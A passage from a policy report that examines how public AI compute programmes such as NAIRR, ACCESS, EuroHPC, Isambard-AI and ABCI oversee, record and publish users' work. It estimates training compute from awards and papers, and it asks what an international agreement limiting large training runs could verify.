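| Cloud computing, on pause | Nvidia DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud |
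| Specialised training hardware | Cerebras |
| Access to models | Anthropic, Groq, OpenAI, SambaNova |
| Software and tools | Databricks, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Lexset, OpenMined, Weights & Biases |

The pauses date from September 2025 at the latest. A condition written into one supplier's arrangements could disappear when that supplier leaves.

How much a supplier can observe depends on what it provides. A company that rents out whole servers sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but usually promises not to look at what is on the servers. A company that answers questions with its own model handles every question and answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use automated systems to look for misuse. They are therefore better placed than a supercomputing centre to notice that a user wants help with a weapon, though they can see much less of what the user does with the answers.

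Measuring these services is also difficult. Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent request comes from a team that wants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o model for a public data website with about a million visitors a month. The team expects to use 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 75 million of output each month, and asks for $16,000 to cover a year. Even this example miscalculates the monthly cost, giving $1,335 instead of the $1,375 it should be at the prices quoted.

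Dollar amounts are a poor guide to FLOP. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but if the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, the website's 1.5 billion tokens a year would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 200 GPU-hours on an H100. That would be trivial under any limit on training. But if an agreement also controlled access to dangerous abilities, who uses the website would matter more than how much compute it uses. NAIRR checks the team that runs the website, but not the million people who query the model through it.

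### Matching projects to suppliers

Every supplier has a representative on the committee that matches approved projects to resources, as Dahan and colleagues explain. The chosen supplier then takes one to three weeks to set up the project team's access.

Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can request that NAIRR hide their proposals from its non-government partners. This is a sensible protection for scientists whose ideas might interest a competitor, but it also means that company representatives can't look for suspicious patterns across all of NAIRR's projects.

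The committee wouldn't be a suitable regulator in any case. Its task is to find capacity for approved projects, and its members include companies whose large training runs an agreement would restrict. OpenAI's representative might recognise a worrying proposal sooner than most academics would, but other states would have good reason to object if OpenAI helped decide which potential rivals could get computing time.

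A few projects get much closer attention. Through what NAIRR calls Deep Partnerships, companies collaborate with selected research teams instead of just supplying them with resources. Company staff who work with a team every week would probably notice if it abandoned its stated project. But this oversight is a side effect of the collaboration, and most projects have no such partner.

### Who enforces which condition

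Suppose NAIRR gives a university team credits on Microsoft's Azure cloud to train a model that reads medical scans. The team has obligations to NAIRR, which approved the project, and to Microsoft, whose terms govern the account. NAIRR and Microsoft would learn of different breaches.

- The team uses more than its award. Microsoft can stop this automatically when the credits run out.
- A collaborator who works for a foreign university logs in. This breaks NAIRR's rule that every user must work through an eligible US organisation. Microsoft might have a record of the login, but the rule isn't Microsoft's, and it may have no reason to check.
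- The team trains a chatbot instead. It has departed from the project that NAIRR approved, but training a chatbot is an ordinary use of Azure. Microsoft holds the usage records without necessarily having any objection, while NAIRR would object but might not know.
- The team attacks other computers. This violates Microsoft's terms, and the company can suspend the account at once. NAIRR might find out only when the project lead explains why the work has stopped.

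The third case is the serious one for an agreement, because NAIRR's public guidance doesn't require the organisation with the evidence to compare it with the proposal. The guidance requires project leads to report on their progress, but doesn't specify which usage records companies must give the government. A company presumably reports how many credits each project has spent, because NAIRR needs to know how much of the donation remains. Those figures would be enough to detect overspending, but not a change of purpose.

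The two sets of rules can also conflict. For example, one of NAIRR's focus areas is building open-source models, but leading AI companies' commercial terms have often barred customers from using a model's answers to train a competing one. A reviewer might therefore approve a project that the supplier's terms forbid. ACCESS requires users on its awards to follow both its own terms and those of any outside software or service, so project approval wouldn't excuse them from the supplier's terms.

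ACCESS divides its powers more clearly. The organisation that grants access, the project lead and the centre that runs the machine can each suspend a user. The centres and NSF staff can also read the original request under ACCESS's allocation policies, so the people with the job records can see what the project was supposed to do. In 2025 ACCESS began closing the accounts of users with ties to organisations on several US security lists. This shows that a coordinator can enforce a rule across many independently run machines, at least when it can check compliance against a list of names.

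A supplier can refuse a project, close its account or withdraw from NAIRR. The government can end an award, but this wouldn't necessarily stop the team from using the same company's chips. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot advised researchers who expected to produce commercially valuable inventions to approach suppliers directly. A team that lost its award could do the same and pay for access itself. To prevent this, an agreement would have to apply to the supplier's paying customers too.

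### What the Operations Center could change

The new NAIRR Operations Center could make oversight easier, because its portal would give one organisation a list of every project, user and award. The Center could add up a group's allocations across suppliers and, if a user lost access to one supplier, warn the others. However, its announced duties don't include auditing users' work.

To receive the suppliers' logs, the centre would need an agreement with each company on which records to share, how quickly, and who may see them. A reasonable minimum would be a standard record of the project, the number and type of chips, the hours and the dates, plus the tokens used and the model's name for services such as OpenAI's. Companies might accept this more readily than a demand to inspect customers' files.

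The San Diego and Texas centres that will run the Operations Center also supply computers to NAIRR, which creates a conflict of interest. The arrangement is useful for technical support, because their staff know the machines. But if the Operations Center ever had to report breaches to an international body, somebody else should check the records from San Diego and Texas.

### Whether anyone compares the work with the proposal

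The fourth question is whether users ran the work they declared. Operators have the right to find out, and in serious cases they probably would. But without a complaint, a security alert or an obvious anomaly, no one is likely to compare the work that ran with the declaration.

The most systematic check on projects' progress is designed to catch underuse. Under LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), a non-industrial project on EuroHPC's Regular or Extreme Scale routes loses 40 per cent of its award after six months unless it has already used more than 40 per cent. Discoverer likewise counts significant, unexplained underuse as misuse. These rules make sense when other scientists are waiting for the machine, but they would not catch a team secretly training a forbidden model, which could easily use all its hours.

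Automated monitoring has a similarly narrow purpose. LUMI (2026) says its monitoring alerts administrators to disruptions and anomalies. A stable training run that stays within its allocation should not trigger an alert. Support staff may learn what a team is really doing while helping to fix its code, but a team with something to hide could avoid asking for help.

Programs ask users to report on their own work. ACCESS, for example, releases only half the credits on its smaller awards until the project lead sends a progress report, and final reports must mention significant departures from the plan. These reports help programs learn about honest changes of direction, but they don't protect against users who lie.

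Properly comparing jobs with approved proposals is harder at Isambard-AI because different organisations handle them. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access* explains that outside bodies award the time and that the centre can't grant or extend an allocation. UKRI's reviewers judge most proposals but don't watch the jobs, which Bristol's staff run. The University of Bristol holds a description of each project and sends accounting data to funders and the bodies that award time. Users must also provide information about their software and data if the university reasonably asks for it to verify compliance. Bristol and UKRI could therefore check jobs against proposals under the existing terms, but those terms don't require them to.

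An operator could make such a check without reading everybody's files. It could compare each large project's chips, hours, software and file sizes with its proposal, and question the team if they didn't match. It could also pick some projects at random and ask to see their code, training logs and a sample of their data. Random selection matters because a careful cheat would make the visible records fit the proposal. There is a precedent for bringing in outsiders, since auditors acting for UKRI may periodically examine ARCHER2.

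The records also have to last long enough for an inspector to use them. Discoverer may delete individual job details six months after a project ends. Isambard-AI's project and accounting records remain until two years after the service closes, but the university keeps other system logs for at most five years. Suspicion might arise only when someone releases a model long after training it, so an agreement should set a minimum period for keeping job records and apply it to the cloud companies too.

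## Secure environments for sensitive data

Researchers who need medical records, tax files or confidential surveys usually can't copy them onto an ordinary shared supercomputer. They work instead in a secure environment, a closed computing area where approved people carry out approved projects and officials control what enters and leaves. Users there are supervised more closely than holders of ordinary awards, which would suit an international compute agreement. But the laws that keep the data confidential would also bar many foreign inspectors.

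Ordinary NAIRR awards are poorly suited to work with sensitive data. Teams must make their research products openly available, and NAIRR Pilot warns that privacy and security protections differ between providers. For many federal datasets, improper disclosure is a crime punishable by a fine or prison. Removing names isn't enough, because the remaining details can often identify a person when combined with other data. Falvella (2026), in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, warns that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous health records. Models can also leak their training data, because they sometimes memorise parts of it.

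### NAIRR Secure

NAIRR Secure is the part of NAIRR for research on sensitive data. It is led jointly by the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It is a collection of resources and pilot projects rather than a single computer. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes its task as assembling examples of secure facilities and privacy tools, then working out what a permanent version would need. In 2026 NSF still described this work as exploratory.

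Most of the known resources concern health. According to ACR (2024), the American College of Radiology helps lead a medical-imaging collection that joined at the pilot's launch. Datavant, a health-data company, contributed access to its software and staff worth $2.6 million, and Palantir gave access to its data platforms at NIH. According to OpenMined's *One Year In*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used NAIRR Secure resources to develop models that generate cancer reports.

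### The National Secure Data Service

By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues had also listed a secure environment for federal statistics among NAIRR's resources. It belongs to the National Secure Data Service (NSDS), a planned government-wide service for finding and combining official data. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a statistical agency within NSF, is running the NSDS demonstration that Congress ordered in 2022.

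America's DataHub, a consortium that carries out projects for NCSES, published the specification in *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service* (2024). The environment has to run on servers in the US, and the contractor can't do any of the work abroad. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, won the contract, which America's DataHub puts at $8.97 million for the two years to August 2026.

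NORC has since moved users from the testbed to a production version, but NCSES's *About the NSDS* still calls the environment a prototype under evaluation. Getting data into it is slow because each agency has its own restrictions on moving confidential files (America's DataHub calls the process complicated and lengthy). So although the environment is on NAIRR's list, a researcher with an award still needs agreement from the agency that owns the federal records before starting work on them.

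### From application to released result

A university economist might want to use confidential NCSES survey records to study why scientists leave research. She would apply through a portal shared by 16 federal statistical agencies, naming her whole team, describing the method and expected results, and explaining why public data wouldn't be enough. In 2025, reviews took an average of 53 days for applications involving one agency's data and 129 days for those involving several agencies, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Four agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets that year, mainly because they lacked staff. An international compute agreement that relied on similar reviews could face the same delays and staff shortages.

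When her project is approved, the economist doesn't yet have access to the data. Under the procedure in NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a senior official at her university must sign a licence that allows only statistical uses of the data. She also submits a security plan that lists each workstation's serial number and describes how its monitor is positioned so that passers-by can't read the screen. Each researcher signs a notarised promise not to disclose anything, and some agencies require a background check.

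The checks at login are stricter too. NIH is strengthening its identity checks with services such as Login.gov and ID.me, which can check a person against their official documents. On Frontier, Oak Ridge's largest supercomputer, users of protected data need a security token and an approved internet address, and they have a different username for every project. These rules are part of CITADEL, a security framework described in *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, a paper from OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that operates Frontier.

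Government-designated officials must approve any outside data that users upload to the NSDS environment. When NORC began moving restricted files in from another enclave, it made each team specify the exact folders and get several approvals before the transfer.

Once the data is in the secure environment, the researcher works without access to the open internet. ERDC's *User Training Guide* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in Washington State's education data enclave, which NORC helps manage. Users analyse the data on a remote desktop with no web access. Frontier's protected jobs can't reach the internet either. The system restarts each node before and after a protected job, and during the job the node can read only the protected storage.

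The economist then needs permission to take her results out. Reviewers look for anything that could identify a person, such as a table showing that a small town has one unemployed physicist. They can check a table in minutes, but nobody can tell whether a trained model has memorised a patient's record by reading its billions of numbers.

NIH has dealt with this by restricting the models themselves. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classifies generative models trained on controlled genomic data, including their parameters, as derivatives of that data. In 2025 NIH temporarily barred researchers from sharing such models or keeping them after a project ended, while it sought advice on a lasting policy. This is a useful precedent for an agreement because it shows that a research agency can control a finished model as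 well as the computing that produced it.

Throughout the project, the NSDS environment must log what users do so that staff can look for suspicious behaviour. An independent assessor must also examine its security every year. Nightingale, a cluster in Illinois for health data, has an annual outside audit too, according to Northwestern University's *NU@Nightingale*. These audits cover data protection, so an auditor could pass a facility without asking what kind of model anyone had trained there.

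### The UK's borrowed enclaves

British researchers call a secure environment a trusted research environment, or TRE. Most TREs have little computing power, while supercomputers lack the controls that data owners require. FRIDGE, a project involving the Alan Turing Institute, lets an existing TRE use part of an AIRR supercomputer.

O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, gives the arrangement with King's College London as one example. The University of Bristol cuts off a group of Isambard-AI's computers from the internet and from the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to King's. King's sets them up as an extension of its own TRE and opens a secure connection between the two parts. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE*, the TRE's managers don't have to rewrite their agreements with data owners, because the borrowed computers formally belong to the TRE.

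The team plans to test this on three large health datasets, including UK Biobank's records of 500,000 people and a collection of 170,000 brain scans. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* lists studies of heart imaging, breast cancer and the brain. In February 2026 O'Reilly said that fitting FRIDGE into AIRR's allocation process was still one of the main challenges, and offered other supercomputing centres a trial from that summer.

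FRIDGE also divides the evidence an inspector would want between Bristol and King's. Bristol knows how many chips it has lent and for how long, but King's controls the work. Bristol's staff could technically look inside, although the hosting agreement forbids it. A follow-up project, TRUSTEE, is evaluating confidential computing, in which the processor protects data from the machine's owner. If it works as planned, O'Reilly says, a host that broke the agreement still couldn't see the data "or what is being done with it". This would protect patients, but it would hide a forbidden training run equally well. Bristol could still calculate an upper limit on the run's size from the number of chips and hours used.

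### Where secure environments do better than ordinary awards

| Question | Ordinary award | Secure environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the machine? | Named team and employer, mostly declared | Named people with signed undertakings and stronger identity checks |
| For what purpose? | Approved proposal | Approved proposal tied to particular datasets |
| How much computing? | Operator's job records | The same kind of records |
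| Is the declared work the work that ran? | Staff rarely check | Officials control data going in and results coming out; logs record users' actions |
| Can another state confirm it? | No established procedure | No established procedure, and confidentiality laws are a further obstacle |

Secure environments help most with the fourth question. A team allowed to bring in only brain scans would struggle to train a general chatbot, because it would have no large collection of text and couldn't download one. The control on outputs is even more useful, because a model stays inside the environment until a reviewer releases it. On an ordinary machine, a team could copy a forbidden model elsewhere before anyone noticed.

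The reviewers would need different instructions, though. At present they check for personal information, so a model that could help someone design a toxin might pass if it revealed nothing about any patient. They also usually work for the host state or one of its institutions, so while they might stop a dishonest research group, they would be much less likely to stop their own government.

### Why inspectors can't simply go in

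In April 2025 NIH barred "countries of concern", a US government list that includes China and Russia, from its controlled-access data. Falvella traces the ban to a 2024 executive order and a Justice Department rule that restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data. US policy would prohibit a Chinese inspector from seeing what a team was training on NIH genomic data. Even an inspector from a friendly country would have trouble getting access to NCSES's records, because the licence allows only statistical uses, which don't include checking compliance with a treaty.

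There are good reasons for these restrictions. People give researchers their health records on the understanding that few others will see them, and an intelligence service could use the same records to find and pressure officials. But a state that wanted to hide a large training run could also put it in a medical enclave and use patient privacy as an excuse to refuse inspection. An inspector outside the enclave couldn't easily tell this refusal from an honest one.

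### What an operator could show without revealing the data

An inspector may be able to rule out a large training run from the number of chips, the hours used and the size of the released files, and would seldom need to see a patient's record. Suppose an operator reports that a project used 64 H100s for 300 hours and took out two megabytes of results. At their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the 10²⁴ at which the MIRI draft would ban a run. Two megabytes is also far too small for a large language model. Staff at secure environments already decide whether summaries are safe to release, and they could review a report like this as they would a table of survey results.

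For harder questions, the states could use a shared secure facility. Both would approve a short program to examine the full logs there, and reviewers from both would check its output, perhaps just "yes" or "no", before releasing it. Neither state's inspectors would take the logs out of the facility.

Privacy-preserving record linkage might also help with the problem that nobody adds up a group's awards. In this technique, two organisations convert names and other identifying details into codes, then match the codes without exchanging the original lists. Two national programs could use it to find groups with awards in both countries and total their hours. But a state could defeat the check by leaving a group off its list.

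Parts of this already work. NCSES's *Core Features and Prototypes* reports two successful pilots of this kind of linkage, and a further pilot is testing secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without sharing their data. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes a finished NAIRR project on protected student records from more than one institution. The partners in these projects were cooperating and all wanted a correct answer. Parties to an agreement would have to allow for a partner that supplied false logs. Privacy techniques can't correct false data, so the parties would need some independent evidence that the logs covered every chip.

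### How much training fits inside

Many secure environments are too small to matter to a limit on large training runs. The University of Michigan's *Secure Enclave Services (SES) GPU Offering* describes a cluster of five servers with two Nvidia A40s each. At 40 per cent utilisation, those ten chips would need about six months to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft, and about 50 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

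The NSDS environment connects to a high-performance computing system, but NCSES doesn't give the number of chips. The specification requires statistical software and enough capacity to handle tables with more than 100 million records. That is a lot of data for economic research, but the figure is little help in judging whether anyone could train a large model there.

Frontier's security measures for protected projects wouldn't prevent a large training run. They only delay the start of each job slightly while the nodes restart. The machine has more than 37,000 AMD GPUs, and OLCF says that protected projects can reach the same computing resources as ordinary ones. By AMD's figures, each GPU can perform about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, a tenth of the machine would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks, and the whole machine would pass 10²⁵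 in the same time. A team would still need an enormous allocation and permission to bring in the training data.

FRIDGE could also grow large, since its team is looking for ways to support hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers. O'Reilly doesn't say how many of Isambard-AI's chips Bristol would set aside. An agreement would therefore have to count the chips in secure environments in full, even though inspectors would see less of the work done on them.

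## Publication and reporting duties

Outside secure environments, most programs publish some information about the projects they support and ask users for at least one written report. This published information is one of the few parts of these programs that a foreign government can examine without the host state's help. But few of the published records or user reports include the amount of computing used for a particular model, and users write most of them after the work is over.

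### What the programs publish and ask for

According to Michael and Middelkoop, NAIRR's website lists each project's title, abstract, lead, the lead's affiliation and the resources the project received. In its first call, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot promised to post all of these except the resources, so the list has become more useful for estimating compute. Project leads send two or three paragraphs after one month and again after six, then a three-page final report, according to Columbia University. They must also publish their results and release everything the project produces "to the extent possible".

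The separate ACCESS program has similar rules. It publishes each award with the project lead's name and institution, and it won't support proprietary or confidential work, even by companies. Progress reports can be up to three pages long, and those for renewals of the largest awards must explain any change of plan and any large amount of unused time.

EuroHPC JU places lighter general duties on its users. It expects AI Factory users to acknowledge the computer in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the work and submit a report when the allocation ends. Each call also sets its own conditions, so a company on an industrial route may have different duties from a university on the science route.

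Public information about companies' awards varies. EuroHPC JU's page on LAIONsynthscale, a company-led project, names the leader and the machine and breaks down the hours. FFplus, a European scheme that funds small firms' work on generative AI, published much less about its first 18 studies. CESGA's *The first FFplus open call for innovation studies was successful* lists each study's title and its coordinator's country. One German entry is titled Geo-Llama, which suggests a version of Meta's Llama model, but an inspector would have to guess the rest. Each successful study produces a "success story" meant to inspire other companies, but a failed study may leave no public account, even though it could have used just as much computing.

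| Program | Public record of an award | Reports from users | Open results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Lead, affiliation, title, abstract, resources | Updates at 1 and 6 months; final report | Required, "to the extent possible" |
| ACCESS | Lead, institution, title, abstract, award | Progress report for the second half of most awards; final report | Required |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Varies from a title to a breakdown of hours | Report after the allocation | Depends on the call |
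| ABCI, discounted use | Organisation, responsible person, project name, summary | Yearly results report | Public version of the report |
| ABCI, standard use | No comparable duty | Advance notice of any publication | No comparable duty |

In the UK, UKRI could use the accounting data it gets from Bristol to publish the hours each project used alongside the hours it was awarded. The program's first official evaluation reported totals that nobody can match to a particular paper.

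### ABCI's discount for openness

ABCI charges less for "development acceleration use". For fiscal 2025, ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use* requires an organisation to apply for the discount before the project starts and to meet criteria on purpose, openness, and user type or funding.

An AI project can easily pass the purpose test, because developing or tuning advanced models, preparing training data, applying AI to other subjects and training specialists all qualify. To pass the openness test, the organisation must agree to let ABCI publish its name, the responsible person's name, the project's subject and purpose, and a summary. It must also agree to submit a results report every fiscal year, and ABCI publishes a version of it.

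The last test excludes most companies. The user must be a university, public body or non-profit in Japan, or the work must be part of a publicly funded research project whose outline can also be published. Applicants who rely on public funding send a copy of the contract or award notice. The rules for fiscal 2024 also admitted small companies spending their own money, if they could prove that no large company backed them. From 2025 these small companies had to pay the standard price, even if they were willing to publish.

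This discount rewards honest groups for being open, and users may resent it less than a compulsory rule. It does little to stop someone from hiding a forbidden training run, because they could pay the standard price and file no results report. Standard customers have to notify ABCI before they present results at a conference or in a press release, but this rule doesn't affect a customer who never announces any results.

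An inspector could still use the choice to decide whom to question. Nearly every eligible university would presumably take the discount, so those that paid full price would make a reasonable shortlist. Some would have innocent reasons, such as an industrial partner that wanted confidentiality. To make the discount useful in an agreement, ABCI would have to share that list with inspectors and offer the lower price to private companies too.

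### Reading an award as an inspector would

A typical announcement gives only enough information to estimate a rough upper limit on a project's compute. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, announced that Chinmay Hegde's NAIRR project on AI vision models would receive 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. Delta has 400 A100s and 400 of the slower A40s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the award could supply about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP on the A100s or half as much on the A40s. Either amount would be enough for one run above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold or for hundreds of small runs, so an inspector would need to ask the team which it planned.

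Sometimes even the unit is unclear. In 2024 four European start-ups won the Large AI Grand Challenge, a European Commission competition. LUMI named them and reported that they would share 8 million "computational hours" over 12 months on LUMI and Leonardo. If one winner used an equal share, 2 million hours, for a single run on Leonardo, which has four A100s per node, the run would come to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP if the hours were GPU-hours and 3.6 × 10²⁴ if they were node-hours. The first figure is just under the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the second is well over it.

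A research paper can give much of the information that an award notice leaves out. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of language models trained for research on how such models memorise text. It acknowledges NAIRR award NAIRR240294 and states that the results and models in the paper used 200,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 64 A100s in Nvidia's cloud. That is just over four months with all 64 chips running continuously.

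The paper also gives the size of each model and the number of tokens it was trained on. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so an inspector can estimate the total FLOP without the team's help. The table covers the 17 models in the paper's main, timing and interference experiments.

| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per model | FLOP for the group |
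|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 billion | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²² |
| 2 | 8 billion | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | 1 billion | 500 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10²¹ |
| 11 | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| **17** | | | | **7.0 × 10²²** |

At 40 per cent utilisation, 200,000 hours on A100s would yield 9.0 × 10²² FLOP, so the models account for nearly four-fifths of that total. Tests, failed runs and a few further models could easily explain the rest. The two largest runs both exceeded the MIRI draft's monitoring level, and its rules would have required the team to get approval for each.

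The unexplained 2 × 10²² FLOP is also enough for another, undisclosed run above that level. There couldn't have been a banned run, because even at peak speed the A100s would have performed only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 200,000 GPU-hours. This assumes that the 200,000 figure is correct and complete, but the team's wording covers the work presented in the paper, so the figure might exclude a model that they trained and left out. Nvidia's usage records could show whether there was one. Wei and colleagues list the GPU-hours for each run in an appendix, so an inspector could check the runs one by one.

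They also released their code, data and saved models from different stages of training. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of training, from one saved model to the next, and check whether the result was close to the published one. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) warns that the same design and settings don't guarantee exactly the same training results on different devices, so inspectors would have to agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept.

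### Late and incomplete reports

*Hubble* came out in October 2025, at least nine months after NAIRR made the award, if the first two digits of the award number stand for the year, as they seem to. That is quick for academic research, but far too slow for an agreement meant to stop a training run in progress. ABCI's results reports are due by 30 April, a month after the fiscal year ends. A group could finish a run in April and not have to report it for almost 13 months, while a thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in one month.

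Reports due at the end of an award are also hard to enforce, because the program has no more compute time to withhold from that project. It can only count a missing report against the team's next application. ACCESS avoids part of the problem by holding back half of each smaller award until a report arrives. There is little evidence on how many users file their reports. Axner's totals for EuroHPC, for instance, cover 2,334 projects and the hours they were awarded, but not the number of reports EuroHPC received, which an agreement would also need.

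Honest researchers often don't know how much compute they used. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) estimates its GPU-hours as if every experiment had worked the first time, and says the actual total was probably much higher. It also adds A100 hours to GH200 hours, although a GH200 is about three times as fast. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* lists the hardware for its runs but gives no total, because its researchers hadn't verified one that included preliminary and failed runs. Neither paper suggests any deception. Researchers have had little reason to keep complete accounts of their compute use, and a program that asks for three pages on the science is unlikely to get such accounts.

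Large projects can report their compute better. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens at Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. The developers estimate that the training run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times the limit in the MIRI draft. The six-operations rule gives a similar figure, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Their figure for chip time is less certain. They put the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours but call this an underestimate, because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. They also estimate that a well-prepared team could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. An inspector who accepted 6 million as the full amount might miss nearly 3 million GPU-hours, twice the largest award in the UK's open call.

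Public records are most useful for finding connections between projects. They give a name and usually a date for each award, so anyone can look for the same people on NAIRR's list, in EuroHPC's announcements and in the acknowledgements of papers, and begin to total their awards across programs, which no program does. *Hubble* gives its award number, which makes this easy. ABCI's suggested acknowledgement names only the discount program, so a reader couldn't tell which of a university's several projects had paid for the work.

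### Publication or confidential disclosure

Publication duties can conflict with the purpose of an agreement. A team that trained a dangerous model on NAIRR would be expected to release it. The team might argue that "to the extent possible" allowed it to withhold the model, but the phrase is vague and the default is release. No government can recall a model's weights (its parameters) or a more efficient training method once they are online.

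An agreement could instead require disclosure only to an inspectorate. The programs already separate public from private information. ACCESS publishes its awards but shows the full requests only to the applicants, reviewers, program staff, computing centres and NSF, unless the project lead agrees to wider release. ABCI asks for a publishable version of each results report, which implies a fuller one may exist. An agreement could add an inspectorate to the authorised readers. Companies might prefer this to public disclosure, because they could report a model's size and training data without telling their competitors.

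Confidential disclosure has drawbacks. Thousands of researchers can check a public release for mistakes or false claims, while an inspectorate might have a few dozen staff. Governments outside the agreement, and the public in every country, would have to trust those staff. The inspectorate's files would also describe many countries' most advanced work in one place, making them an obvious target for spies. Much safety research also depends on openness. For example, the *Hubble* models are useful for studying privacy because outsiders know exactly what text they were trained on.

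Openness is therefore worth keeping for most projects. *Hubble*'s largest model has 8 billion parameters and used less than a fortieth of the compute that the MIRI draft would ban, so releasing it adds little to what anyone could already download. An agreement could keep the programs' current rule as the default and make an exception when a specialist review finds that a model or method could help someone cause serious harm. In those cases, the team would give the weights and methods only to the inspectorate. The award, the hours and the total FLOP should be public either way, because they wouldn't help anyone build the model.

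### What a useful report would add

NAIRR's final report already takes up to three pages, and a table with a few more facts would make it much easier to check:

- for every training run above an agreed size, the dates, the type and number of chips, and the operator's job numbers
- the number of parameters and training tokens, the numerical precision, and the total FLOP calculated from them
- the model that the run started from, if there was one, and the compute that had already gone into it
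- the hours spent on everything else, including failed runs and generating data
- any other awards or paid computing that contributed to the same model
- a digital fingerprint of the finished model, meaning a short code computed from its weights

The fourth item is the most useful for catching omissions. The hours for all the runs and other work should add up to the operator's own total, so a team that left out a large run would have to explain the gap. An inspector could later use a fingerprint to confirm that a file was the model in the report, without the team having to publish the model. This would work only for an exact copy, because any further training changes the fingerprint.

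Most of this would take little extra work if the team recorded it from the first day. The operator could fill in the chips, dates and hours from its job records, and the team would add the facts about the model. For large runs, the report should be due within days of the run's end, and the operator should hold back the rest of the award until it receives the report.

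## Capacity kept for governments and national priorities

The reviews and reporting duties of the open calls apply to only part of each machine's computing time. Governments keep the rest for national users, chosen companies and their own work, including safety tests of AI models. The reserved share is at least half on EuroHPC's machines, while the UK, the US and Japan publish no overall figure. Most of the reserved time probably goes to ordinary science. But a state could use it to train a large model without applying through an open call, so an agreement may have less reason to worry about the open-call projects, which the programs examine most closely, than about projects using reserved time.

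### National shares of EuroHPC machines

The EU's share of the time on a EuroHPC machine depends on how much of the cost it pays. Under EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation, this share can't exceed 50 per cent on the largest machines or 35 per cent on mid-sized ones. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* set the same 50 per cent limit for the AI Factories' new supercomputers. The remaining time belongs to the host state or, if several states paid, to the group, which decides how to divide it. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets access rules for the EU's share only.

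In the Czech Republic, for example, EuroHPC awards 35 per cent of the Karolina supercomputer through its calls, according to IT4Innovations' *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*. According to Axner (2021), *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures*, EuroHPC had half of LUMI, in Finland, and Sweden had 3.5 per cent, which Sweden's national computing body would award through its own calls. Sweden's share alone was more powerful than Dardel, a supercomputer in Sweden. To learn who was using LUMI, an inspector would need project lists from EuroHPC and from every country that helped pay for it.

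Applications for national time often go through scientific review too, as the Swedish calls show, but each country chooses its own rules. The 2024 regulation restricts AI-optimised machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. That condition is vague, and it probably doesn't apply to the national half, because it is one of the access conditions that the Governing Board sets.

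Since January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) has allowed states to transfer some of their computing time to EuroHPC, mainly for start-ups and small firms.

### One machine's year

The largest AI Factories should have about 25,000 chips each, or 219 million GPU-hours a year if they run continuously. The table divides those hours, assuming that the EU holds its full 50 per cent share and that every category with a limit reaches it. The limits for AI companies and AI science come from EuroHPC JU's 2025 access policy. They apply to EuroHPC's time as a whole, so the split on any one machine could differ. The last column uses the usual rate for an H100.

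| Use | Limit within the EU's half | Share of machine | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state and its partners | Outside the EU's half | 50% | 109.5 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| AI companies (Playground, Fast Lane, Large Scale) | 30% | 15% | 32.9 million | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| AI for science | 25% | 12.5% | 27.4 million | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Paid commercial use | 20% | 10% | 21.9 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
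| Strategic EU projects | 10% | 5% | 11.0 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Other EuroHPC calls | The remainder | 7.5% | 16.4 million | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

In this example, EuroHPC's open calls for AI companies, AI science and other research cover 35 per cent of the machine. If nobody used the commercial or strategic time, the calls could cover up to 50 per cent. The national half could supply enough compute for a training run above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the strategic share, the smallest in the table, could supply enough for a run above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

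### Strategic projects, emergencies and defence

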